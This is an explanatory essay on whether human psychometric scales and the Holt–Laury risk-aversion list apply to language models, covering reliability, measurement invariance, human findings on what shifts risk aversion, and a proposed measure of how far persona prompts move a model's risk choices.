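# Do human psychometric scales apply to language models? Risk aversion, its manipulability, and the alternatives

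## What has to hold before a human scale can be used on a machine?

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, by turning a person's answers to a questionnaire or choices in a task into a number. In the last few years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and scored the answers by the same rules.

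A researcher asks a language model to rate a typical questionnaire item, "I worry about things," from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the model answers 2. After a few more items, the researcher reports that the model is low in neuroticism, the tendency to easily feel worry, sadness and other unpleasant emotions. Psychologists could defend this inference if the respondent were a person, but every part of their defence depends on data about people. The same is true of the lottery tasks economists use to measure risk aversion, the preference for a safer option over a riskier one of equal or higher expected value.

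### From an answer to a trait

Neuroticism is a construct, meaning a property that test designers want to measure and have to infer from answers. It is also a trait, a stable disposition that differs between individuals and appears across situations. Most personality questionnaires cover five broad traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

A single answer is weak evidence of a trait. Someone may choose 2 on a questionnaire item because she has had a good week, or because she takes the word "things" in it to mean money. Psychologists therefore add up the answers to many items and expect the peculiarities of each to cancel out. *If Gordon Allport was right* describes this practice and criticises it, following the psychologist Gordon Allport, who thought that traits found this way describe an abstract average person and no actual individual.

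The ten-item anxiety scale in the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a collection of questionnaire items, shows how designers combine answers into a score. Eight items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement signals more anxiety ("Am always worried about something"), and two are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement signals less ("Rarely worry"). On a five-point scale, the scorer replaces each reverse-keyed answer with 6 minus that answer before averaging.

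Scales include reverse-keyed items because some people agree with almost anything, a habit that *Two Forms of Social Inequality in Students' Socio-Emotional Skills* calls "yeah-saying". On a five-point anxiety scale, a person who ticks 4 throughout scores 4 on each forward-keyed item and 2 on each reverse-keyed one. If the scale has equal numbers of both, the person averages 3, the midpoint, which is right for someone whose answers carry no information. With eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, the same person averages 3.6 and looks somewhat anxious.

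### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores across items, occasions or wordings. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus error, and reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true ones. Researchers can estimate it by testing the same people twice. More often they test once and check whether the items agree with each other, using a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, gives its standardised form:

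α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the mean correlation between pairs of items, after the scorer flips the reverse-keyed items. With ten items and r = 0.2, alpha is 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. With r = 0.61, it is 6.1 / 6.49, or about 0.94. A common rule of thumb treats 0.7 as acceptable and 0.9 as excellent, so ten weakly correlated items can pass. The IPIP anxiety scale has an alpha of 0.84, which corresponds to a mean correlation of roughly 0.34.

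A high alpha does not show what the items have in common. Neuroticism can increase r, but so can anything else that makes the answers rise and fall together. Near-duplicate wording does this. Alkhadim gives the example of one item about the fear of upsetting "important others" and another about the fear of upsetting parents, where the second is more or less contained in the first. A habit of agreeing also increases r if most items are forward-keyed.

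Alpha also rises with the number of items. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats an old calculation for a scale that mixes three unrelated dimensions, with items correlating at 0.30 inside each dimension. Six such items give an alpha of 0.28 and eighteen give 0.64, though the scale still measures three separate things. The mean correlation over all pairs of items rises only from 0.06 to about 0.09, so most of the increase in alpha comes from tripling the number of items. The same review treats an alpha above 0.90 as grounds for suspecting redundant items, which would include the 0.94 above. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that internal consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a scale to measure one construct.

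A low alpha can also mislead. *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education* used a very short questionnaire, with about two items per trait, and found internal consistencies between 0.35 and 0.55. The questionnaire's designers had deliberately picked dissimilar items to cover more of each trait. Earlier research had still found that scores from two sittings correlated at about 0.75 on average, and that the short form predicted outcomes about as well as much longer ones.

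It also matters for machines that alpha is calculated from correlations between items across respondents. It therefore describes a test in a particular population and cannot be calculated from one respondent's single set of answers.

### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the interpretation placed on it. Psychologists cannot observe a construct such as worry directly, so they collect several kinds of indirect evidence. *Development and validation of the Penn State Worry Questionnaire* reports such evidence for a 16-item questionnaire. Its scores correlated with measures expected to be related to worry (convergent validity) and did not correlate with measures of more distant constructs (discriminant validity). The scores also distinguished between students who met all, some or none of the diagnostic criteria for generalised anxiety disorder.

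A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome, such as whether a school-leaver completes the move into vocational training. It has ecological validity if its scores match behaviour in ordinary settings outside the test. Jung, Lutz and colleagues apply ecological and convergent validity to 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. The low neuroticism score of the model that returned a 2 would have ecological validity if it went with some difference in the text the model writes for users.

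In the Penn State study, worry scores did not correlate with other measures of anxiety or depression among 34 patients with generalised anxiety disorder. The developers concluded that worry is a separate construct in severely anxious people. They may be right, but the result also means that evidence from one population does not automatically apply to another.

### Measurement invariance

The formal version of this concern is measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two populations, so that equal scores mean the same thing in both. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define it as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the set of answers, w the trait level, v a subgroup of the population and F the probability distribution of the answers. This means that among respondents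 with the same trait level, the distribution of answers is the same in every subgroup.

A simple model of one item makes this easier to see:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept is the answer that a person with an average trait level (zero) tends to give, and the loading is how much the answer changes with each unit of the trait. Suppose that in one country the neuroticism item "I worry about things" has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1. An answer of 2 then suggests someone one unit below average. In a second country, where people consider it bad manners to complain, the intercept is 2, so the same answer suggests someone average. In a third, an odd translation reduces the loading to zero, so the answer carries no information about neuroticism.

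Researchers test for invariance in steps. Configural invariance requires the same items to group into the same factors, which are statistical dimensions along which items vary together. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Comparing average scores between groups requires scalar invariance.

Psychologists learned to check all this by taking questionnaires from one culture to another. When the anthropologist Michael Gurven and his team studied the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, they found two dimensions of personality, prosociality and industriousness, instead of the standard model's five, which is a failure at the first step (UC Santa Barbara, *WEIRD Science*). The economist Rachid Laajaj and his colleagues analysed a far larger sample, 94,751 respondents to 29 face-to-face surveys in 23 low- and middle-income countries.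 They concluded that the usual questions generally fail to measure the intended traits (*Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, 2019; "WEIRD" stands for western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). One symptom was contradictory answers to questions about the same thing (Connecticut Public, 2019). Laajaj and his colleagues say that response habits, the interviewers' presence and low education can combine to distort the scores.

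Other results are more favorable to the questionnaires. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of the field, cites a large study in which the five-factor structure mostly reappeared across countries. It also cites evidence of metric invariance across 31 countries for every factor except neuroticism, the trait in the opening example. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a short Big Five test that reached configural and metric invariance in 19 countries, but not full scalar invariance. So even between countries, a difference in average neuroticism scores may come from different item intercepts rather than a difference in the trait.

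### Language models as respondents

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. To produce an answer, the software draws one of these, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose that after the worry item the model assigns probability 0.6 to "2", 0.3 to "3" and 0.1 to "1". At a temperature setting of 1, the software draws from these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 it gives more weight to the likelier answers, which raises the probability of "2" to about 0.78, and close to zero it picks "2" every time. A researcher can also skip the draw and take the weighted average, which is 2.2. The "2" in the report therefore depends partly on how the researcher ran the test.

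Developers train these models in stages. They first train a base model on an enormous amount of human writing, and it continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant that follows requests, and it also shapes how the assistant describes itself. A user can then add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. If the prompt says that the model is an accountant who worries about small mistakes, the 2 may well become a 5.

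*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats measurement invariance as a necessary condition for comparing scores between populations. To test for it, researchers estimate the loadings, intercepts and noise terms separately on a sample of model answers and on a human sample. A statistically significant difference between the two sets of estimates is enough to reject invariance in its strong form.

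A sample is harder to define for machines than for humans. A human sample consists of separate people, while a machine sample might consist of many different models, repeated draws from one model, or one model under a hundred persona prompts. These are three different populations, and in the third, much of the variation comes from whoever wrote the prompts.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for a mathematical psychology of AI, adds requirements that have no close human counterpart. It defines reliability as similar scores across repeated runs, paraphrased prompts, random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws), tool configurations and model updates. It also requires invariance across models, languages, domains and deployment settings. These requirements seem right, but a neuroticism test could meet them all and still measure something else.

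Not everyone accepts invariance as the standard. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), a study of personas that models play, points out that human data often fail the same checks across racial and cultural groups. It therefore rejects the checks as evidence of what a model can do, calling that use of them "trivial and irrelevant". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, notes that some cross-cultural researchers find strict invariance too restrictive, while Meuleman and colleagues answer that violations distort the conclusions.

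The objection has some force against using invariance to score how well a model imitates a person. It gives much less support to the claim that a model is low in neuroticism. That claim compares the model with people, and if such comparisons are already doubtful between two human groups, that is a reason to be more careful with machines.

### The case for borrowing human tests

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) give the fullest argument for using human questionnaires on language models in *AI Psychometrics*. Earlier work linking AI and psychometrics mostly concerned ability. In the 1960s, for example, Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies from an intelligence test. Pellert and colleagues turn to personality, values and attitudes, where questions have no correct answers.

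Their argument starts from the training text, which contains traces of its many authors' personalities, values and prejudices. A model that learns to predict this text inevitably acquires psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking". Those traits may then affect how it behaves when a company uses it to, for example, sort job applications or moderate posts. Most questionnaires consist of sentences, which language models can process, so a researcher can give a model the items directly and get a profile with little effort, using instruments that psychologists have already refined.

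For their demonstration, the researchers used the 44-item Big Five Inventory on six English-language models and three German-language ones, all older models from the BERT family and its relatives rather than chat assistants. For each item, they had the model compute the probability that the statement implied each possible response, then combined the probabilities using the questionnaire's normal scoring rules. The English-language models scored low in neuroticism and high in agreeableness and extraversion, which the researchers call the mark of a "relatively balanced and well-adapted personality". They left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, partly because the output of such models varies from sample to sample and partly because outsiders cannot inspect them.

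One of Pellert and colleagues' results bears on invariance. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German. They suggest that such gaps could come from the translation of the items or from differences between the English and German training text. Either way, the model has two agreeableness scores, and the questionnaire provides no basis for choosing which to report.

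The paper describes several of its assumptions as "so far untested". It adds that the reliability and validity of the borrowed tests need continued work, and that nobody has yet established how a model's traits affect its behaviour in use. Markus Strohmaier, a co-author, later took up part of that work with Jung and colleagues, and they found moderate reliability when they varied the items and prompts of tests for sexism, racism and morality.

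A more cautious version of the argument does not assume that models have traits in the human sense. According to *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, researchers can still use the questionnaires to describe how a model responds under stated prompts and to compare models. Critics who consider it a category mistake to give human tests to machines would probably object less to this use. But it also changes what the report in the opening example means. "Low in neuroticism" then describes only how one model, under one prompt, rates a particular set of sentences, and a reader could not infer from it that the model will stay calm, or do anything else, outside the questionnaire.

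## How is risk aversion measured in people, and what changes it?

Questionnaires that measure attitudes to risk typically ask people whether they are generally willing to take risks or try to avoid them. Many economists distrust the answers because people can call themselves risk-takers without risking anything. They prefer to have people choose between lotteries, which are sets of possible payments with known probabilities, such as a 30% chance of $2.00 and a 70% chance of $1.60. The most cited of these tasks, the Holt–Laury list, has ten such choices, and researchers have also given it to language models.

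### Expected utility and relative risk aversion

The list relies on expected utility theory, in which a person assigns each sum of money x a utility u(x), or how much it is worth to her. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its payments, weighted by their probabilities, and she chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, losing $6 lowers her utility more than winning $6 raises it, so she is risk averse.

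Economists often assume a particular form for the utility function, called constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

The number r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If r is 0, utility equals money and the person is risk neutral, so she cares only about the expected value, which is the probability-weighted average payment. A positive r means risk aversion and a negative r means risk seeking. At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of x replaces it.

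Suppose a coin toss pays $4 or $16, for an expected value of $10. For someone with r = 0.5, the utilities of the two payments are 4 and 8, which average 6. A guaranteed $9 also has a utility of 6, so she would accept $9 in place of the gamble. Someone with r = 1 would accept $8, while a risk seeker with r = −1 would want about $11.66.

If the coin toss instead pays $400 or $1,600, all utilities grow by the same factor, and the person with r = 0.5 accepts $900. So under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying all payments by the same number should not change anyone's choices between lotteries.

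### The Holt–Laury list

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this prediction with a list of ten decisions. In each, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Option A is the safer one because its two payments are close together. The probability p of the higher payment is the same for both options. It is 1/10 in the first decision and rises by 1/10 each time, until in the tenth decision the higher payment is certain. The expected values are:

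A: 1.60 + 0.40p

B: 0.10 + 3.75p

A − B: 1.50 − 3.35p

Option A's expected payoff is higher by about $1.17 in decision 1 and by $0.16 in decision 4, but option B's is higher by $0.175 in decision 5. A risk-neutral person therefore picks A in the first four decisions and B in the last six. Even the most cautious person should pick B in decision 10, because B then pays a certain $3.85 and A a certain $2.00.

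The score is the number of safe choices, and each score corresponds to a range of r. For someone with r = 0.5, option A in decision 6 has an expected utility of about 2.71 and option B about 2.61. In decision 7 the figures are 2.74 and 2.94, so this person switches to option B after six safe choices. Anyone with an r between 0.41 and 0.68 would do the same. The boundaries of each range are the values of r at which the two options in a decision have equal expected utility, in this case decision 6 at 0.41 and decision 7 at 0.68.

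| Safe choices | Range of r | Holt and Laury's label | Low stakes, paid | 20 times the stakes, hypothetical | 20 times the stakes, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | very risk loving | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | risk loving | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | risk neutral | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse | 26% | 16% | 19% |
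| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk averse | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | very risk averse | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | highly risk averse | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | "stay in bed" | 1% | 3% | 6% |

The percentages come from the first 175 participants, at three American universities. About half were undergraduates, a third were MBA students and the rest were business-school faculty. For each paid list, the experimenters drew one of the ten decisions at random and paid out its result. At the original stakes, about two thirds of people made more than four safe choices, and the average was 5.2.

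Raising the stakes made people more cautious, but only when the money was real. The average rose to 6.0 safe choices at 20 times the original payments, 6.8 at 50 times and 7.2 at 90 times. At 90 times, option A paid $180 or $144 and option B paid $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people at this level chose option A whenever option B had any chance of paying $9. With hypothetical payments, the averages stayed at around five whatever the stakes. Of the 93 people who answered both the hypothetical and the paid version at 20 times, 44 were more cautious when the money was real, 42 did not change and 7 were less cautious. Holt and Laury conclude that people underestimate how much they will avoid risk when large sums are really at stake. A language model receives no money whatever it chooses, so the hypothetical scores are the natural ones to compare it with.

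Harrison, Johnson and colleagues, in a comment on *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that task order could have affected the results, since most participants did the low-stakes list first, then the hypothetical list and then the high-stakes one. The original data partly address this objection, because participants finished with another low-stakes list and their average returned to about where it had started (5.3 in the main sessions). If they had simply become more cautious as the session went on, the average should have stayed high. Holt and Laury also responded with new data, collected without order effects, in a second article titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*.

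If risk aversion rises with the stakes, no single r describes a person. Constant absolute risk aversion, the main alternative, does worse. A version that fits the low-stakes choices predicts nine safe choices at 20 times the stakes, but people made six. Holt and Laury therefore fitted a function that combines constant relative and constant absolute risk aversion, in which relative risk aversion for a payment of x is r + a(1−r)x^(1−r). They estimated r = 0.269 and a = 0.029, which gives a relative risk aversion of about 0.30 for a payment of $2 and about 1.2 for $180. The ranges in the table are still convenient labels for scores, but they describe how someone chooses at particular stakes.

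### Inconsistent answers

Someone who picks B in decision 5 should not go back to A in decision 6. No value of r justifies the change, because the higher payment has become more likely, which makes B more attractive compared with A. In the first low-stakes round, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 participants went back to A, as did 14 in the last round. Holt and Laury kept them in the data and counted their A choices as usual, because most had a clear switching point with a few apparent errors around it.

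Counting safe choices can hide a failure to understand the task. A person who tosses a coin for every decision makes five safe choices on average, which is close to the human average of 5.2 and which the table labels "slightly risk averse." A person who always picks the first option scores ten. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish caution from inattention by the score alone, just as they cannot distinguish anxiety from a habit of agreeing by the score on an unbalanced questionnaire. They also need the ten individual choices.

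According to Vasco and Vázquez-De Francisco (2025), in *Holt-Laury as a gumball machine*, about 15% of ordinary experimental subjects, such as students and adult volunteers, answer the list inconsistently, compared with 60–70% of children, teenagers and other less usual groups. They studied a visual version in which people choose six times between two gumball machines. Each machine contains five balls with payments written on them, so a 40% chance appears as two balls out of five. They gave the task to 4,972 Spanish adolescents aged 11 to 17, and about 80% of those who completed it answered consistently, compared with 35% in an earlier sample of 715 adolescents who used the written list.

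Some of that improvement probably comes from the shorter task. By the usual standard, a person choosing at random has about an 8% chance of looking consistent over six decisions, compared with about 1% over the original ten. That difference is much too small to explain a rise from 35% to 80%, so the pictures probably helped too. The adolescents with better grades and higher scores on reasoning and financial tests were also more likely to answer consistently, which suggests that the list partly measures whether people can follow it.

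The visual version also produced less risk aversion. About 36% of the consistent adolescents counted as risk neutral, compared with under 4% of those who used the written list. These shares are not entirely comparable, because "risk neutral" on the gumball task covers values of r from −0.79 to 0.09, a much wider range than the −0.15 to 0.15 of the original. When Vasco and Vázquez-De Francisco estimated r directly from both samples, the gumball version lowered it by only 0.073. Even this smaller shift came from how the researchers presented the lotteries, and nothing suggests that the two groups of adolescents differed in how they felt about risk.

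### Do different measures agree?

If risk aversion is a trait, someone who is cautious on one test should tend to be cautious on another, and again six months later. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each participant spent a day completing 39 measures. Of these, 22 were self-reports of willingness to take risks or of related tendencies such as impulsivity, eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking and gambling, and nine came from behavioural tasks, including lottery choices and a game in which people pump up a balloon that may burst. Other researchers have since adapted this battery for 56 language models.

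The average correlation was 0.20 among the self-reports, 0.08 among the behavioural measures, and 0.06 between the two types. To check that the problem was not limited to linear relationships, Frey and colleagues also ranked participants from most to least risk-taking on each measure. If the behavioural tasks had agreed, the same people would have repeatedly ranked near the top. Instead, participants' average ranks were close to what random ranking would produce.

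The researchers found a general factor of risk preference. It explained a good deal of the variation in self-reports and in reported risky activities, but little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks. Choices among lotteries shared a separate, smaller factor. When 109 participants repeated the battery after six months, their scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. The average correlation was 0.68 for individual self-report measures and 0.46 for behavioural measures.

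Low reliability makes two measures look less related than they are. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. For two typical behavioural measures, this gives 0.08 / 0.46, or about 0.17, which is still low. Frey and colleagues applied this correction across the battery and found that the gap between self-reports and tasks remained. They warn, however, that it can exaggerate correlations between very unreliable measures.

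Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a systematic review and meta-analysis with far more data, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between self-reports and tasks it was around 0.1 or less. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so noise is probably not the main reason the correlations are so low.

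Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several other reasons. A laboratory task may be so structured that it overrides people's usual tendencies, and it may partly measure skill with numbers, while someone answering a questionnaire can draw on memories of many past situations. Self-reports may agree with each other partly because people want to describe themselves consistently, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are better measures. Frey and colleagues consider this possibility but find it hard to dismiss the agreement as mere bias, because in research on impulsivity, a related trait, self-reports predict real outcomes such as drug use and financial security better than tasks do.

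The standard deviation of the number of safe choices was about 1.4 in Holt and Laury's low-stakes data. If the list is as reliable as the average behavioural measure in Basel and Berlin, a rough calculation puts the typical error in one person's score at about one safe choice. A person who scores 5 could easily have a "true" score of 4 or 6, and so be anything from risk neutral to clearly risk averse. Averages over hundreds of people are much more precise, but they still depend on the stakes and on how the experimenter presents the lotteries. Anyone who claims that a model is "more risk averse than humans" because it made six safe choices therefore needs to specify which humans, and under which conditions.

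### Gender differences

Many economists consider it established that women are more risk averse than men, but the difference is small on the Holt–Laury list. In the original experiment, men made on average about 0.5 fewer safe choices than women at low stakes, and the difference disappeared at high stakes.

*A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) collected data from 54 published replications with 7,654 participants. Only five replications showed a statistically significant gender difference, when chance alone would produce about three. Women were more cautious in all five. In the pooled data, the difference was significant but was only a sixth of a standard deviation, or roughly a quarter of one safe choice.

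Other tasks show a much larger gap between men and women. In the Investment Game, people divide a sum between a safe account and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 2.5 times the amount invested and a 50% chance of paying nothing. In a task by the economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, people choose one of five lotteries, the first of which pays a guaranteed $16. *Gender differences in risk attitudes* (Filippin, 2016) reports a gap of 0.55 standard deviations on both tasks, compared with 0.17 on the Holt–Laury list and none on a fourth task, in which people decide how many boxes to collect when one box contains a bomb. Filippin and Crosetto point out that the two tasks with large gaps offer a safe option and use fixed 50–50 odds, while the Holt–Laury list does neither, but they could not tell from their data which of these features matters.

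A researcher would report a clear gender difference in risk aversion using only the Investment Game, but almost none using only the Holt–Laury list. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that people's measured risk preference changes considerably with the method. This makes it hard to say which human pattern a language model should match.

### Stress hormones

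Despite these problems, experimenters have tried to change people's risk aversion and measure the change. In the best-known hormone study, *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues raised volunteers' levels of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. Members of the team had earlier found that cortisol rose by 68% in City of London traders over about a week of increasing market volatility, and they wanted to know how such a rise affects financial decisions.

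The researchers gave 36 volunteers hydrocortisone, the pharmaceutical form of cortisol, over eight days and had them choose between lotteries with real payments. The volunteers were 20 men and 16 women, and their cortisol rose 69%, almost exactly the increase seen in the traders, according to Innovations Report's *Stress hormones in traders may trigger 'risk aversion'*. *Understanding Risky Behavior*, a review of the field, describes the trial as a double-blind, placebo-controlled crossover, meaning that each volunteer took both the hormone and a placebo at different times, and neither the volunteers nor the staff running the sessions knew which was which.

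The first spike in cortisol had little effect. After sustained exposure, the volunteers became markedly more risk averse. They also gave too much weight to small probabilities, and this distortion increased more in men than in women. Such overweighting is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its actual probability. Someone who overweights a 10% chance of a bad result will choose more safe options even if her utility function has not changed, so a count of safe choices would mix the two effects.

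By contrast, a later study by Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015), *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, found that cortisol made people take more risk. *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, a review, reports that cortisol and testosterone both increased risky choices but only testosterone made people more optimistic about prices, which suggests that cortisol acted more directly on people's willingness to take risks. The review also notes the limitation that nearly all these results come from men.

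Duration may explain some of the conflict. Before their experiment, Kandasamy's team predicted that a brief rise in cortisol would increase risk taking, if it had any effect, and that a long rise would reduce it. Their data supported only the prediction about the long rise. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on 75 healthy young people, 55 of whom went through a stressful procedure. The stress affected their choices between paid lotteries with known probabilities, but not their reluctance to bet when the probabilities were unknown. Together, these studies make it fairly likely that stress hormones influence risk taking, but they do not establish a direction that holds for every dose and duration.

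### Brain stimulation

Other researchers change brain activity directly, usually in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in self-control. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses that temporarily change the activity of the tissue underneath. Knoch and colleagues reported in 2006 that people chose riskier options after slow pulses suppressed this area on the right side of the brain.

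Exciting the area also appeared to make decisions riskier, although the effect of suppressing it might suggest the opposite. In *Right‑DLPFC rTMS Transiently Modulates Risky Decision‐Making and EEG Oscillatory Activity*, healthy adults played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks and gradually learn which ones pay off. They received fast pulses, which researchers usually regard as excitatory, in one session and a sham treatment in another. They made worse choices during the real stimulation, and their performance returned to normal afterwards. The sham treatment had no comparable effect. Because the task also requires learning, the stimulation may have interfered with that instead of increasing risk taking.

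Studies that apply weak electric currents to the brain have also had mixed results. *Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation on Gambling and Gaming*, a systematic review, includes an experiment with 150 people in five groups that measured risk taking by the point at which people switch from safe to risky options, much as the Holt–Laury list does. Stimulating the left side with the positive electrode reduced risk taking in choices about gains, and stimulating the right side with the negative electrode increased it in choices about losses. In a second experiment, with 100 people, positive stimulation of the right side led to more safe choices. A third, which used alternating current on 18 people, found no effect on risk taking.

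The placement of the second electrode also matters. *Non-invasive brain stimulation can induce paradoxical facilitation* reports that people pumped a simulated balloon fewer times, and so took less risk, when both electrodes were over the prefrontal cortex, one on each side, than when they had only one electrode there or received sham stimulation. With groups of about 20 or 30 people and so many combinations of side, current and task, some of these findings may well be due to chance.

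### Fear, ageing and genes

Experimenters can also manipulate people's emotions. Cohn and colleagues (2015) had financial professionals think about either a booming or a crashing stock market before they made investment decisions. Those who thought about a crash were more fearful and took less risk. This design is appealing because imagining a crash, unlike living through one, doesn't change people's wealth or their expectations about prices.

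Ageing is different because researchers cannot assign people an age. Willingness to take risks tends to decline from early adulthood onwards, and Bonsang and Dohmen (2015) linked older people's lower willingness to weaker cognitive skills. The wider evidence on cognitive skill is inconsistent. Frey and colleagues found no systematic link between cognitive ability and their general factor, though people who were better with numbers took slightly more risk in lotteries. Among adolescents who chose consistently in the gumball study, those with better reasoning skills were more cautious. Weaker skills also lead to more mistakes, which can move a score in either direction depending on the list, so it is difficult to tell a change in preference from a change in accuracy.

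Genetic studies have the same measurement problem. *The Dopamine Receptor D4 Gene (DRD4) and Financial Risk-Taking* examined a gene involved in the brain's response to dopamine and used a Polish version of the Holt–Laury list as one of three measures of risk taking. Any one gene probably has a small effect, and a task with a reliability of 0.25 or 0.46 would obscure much of it. Frey and colleagues therefore recommend that genetic and brain research combine several measures. Differences between carriers of different gene variants may help explain why people differ in risk aversion, but they do not show that an intervention can change it.

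### What counts as changing someone's risk aversion

In the hormone, stimulation and priming experiments, the experimenter changes something in a person's body or emotional state and compares her choices with those of people who did not receive the treatment, or with her own choices under a placebo or sham. Nobody tells her to become more cautious, so if her choices change, the treatment is the most likely explanation. Blinding makes this more convincing, because a volunteer who does not know whether she has taken hydrocortisone cannot easily act out the effect she thinks the researchers want.

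An experimenter could move the score much further by asking people to answer the Holt–Laury list as someone who hates risk would. Most would probably pick A nine times, which would show that they had understood the request but reveal very little about their own attitude to risk or what might change it. Researchers have proposed measuring the manipulability of risk aversion (MoRA) in language models as the distance between a model's choices under two such instructions, one to avoid risk and one to love it.

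## How has the manipulability of risk aversion been measured in language models?

*Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the manipulability of risk aversion as a way to judge AI assistants. People increasingly use language models for help with decisions that involve risk, and the researchers argue that a good assistant should be able to adopt its user's attitude to risk. They tested ten models on the Holt–Laury list.

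### The experiment

The models came from five companies: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-chat and DeepSeek-reasoner, Google's Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Gemma-3-27b, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Before the task, the researchers inserted one of ten contexts, which were short instructions about the model's role. Four assigned an identity: a human being (the model was told to forget that it is an AI), an AI agent, a man, or a woman. Two placed the model in the United States or Europe. One had it live through a national disaster, such as an economic crisis or a pandemic, and one made it a finance minister. The last two directly manipulated risk aversion by telling the model to be either "a highly cautious and risk-avoiding individual" or "an adventure-seeking individual who loves to take risks". The researchers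 also ran the task without any context, and they ran 35 trials of each condition.

The task prompt sets out Holt and Laury's ten decisions with the original payments. The model replies with a single number, the row in which it first picks option B, instead of making ten separate choices. A reply of 5, the risk-neutral answer, means four safe choices, while 8 means seven and 2 means one. The researchers then asked the models to explain their answers.

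The prompt awkwardly tells the model to simulate a process in which "the AI" chooses between the options, even when the context has just told it to forget that it is an AI.

### MoRA and DHRA

For each context, the researchers average the trials into a list of ten numbers, which they call HL. If option A counts as 1 and option B as 0, each number is the share of trials in which the model took the safer option in that decision. The manipulability of risk aversion is then the distance D between two such lists:

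MoRA = D(HL under the risk-avoiding prompt, HL under the risk-loving prompt)

With the usual Euclidean distance, one subtracts the lists decision by decision, squares the ten differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

A second measure, the distance to human risk aversion, compares a model with people:

DHRA = D(average HL over four contexts, Holt and Laury's human averages)

The four contexts are no context, "human", "man" and "woman". A low DHRA means that the model's average answers are close to those of the original participants.

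Suppose a model first picks B at row 8 when prompted to be cautious and at row 2 when prompted to be adventurous. Its two lists of choices differ by 1 in each of rows 2 to 7, so its MoRA is √6, or about 2.45. A second model does the reverse, switching at row 2 under the cautious prompt and at row 8 under the adventurous one. Its MoRA is also 2.45, because squaring removes the sign. The number of safe choices under the cautious prompt minus the number under the adventurous prompt is +6 for the first model and −6 for the second.

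| Row under the cautious prompt | Row under the adventurous prompt | Change in safe choices | MoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | +9 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 2 | +6 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 5 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 8 | −6 | 2.45 |

The table also shows how the square root compresses large shifts. A model that always moves by one row gets a third of the maximum score, though that shift of one safe choice is about the size of the measurement error in a single person's result.

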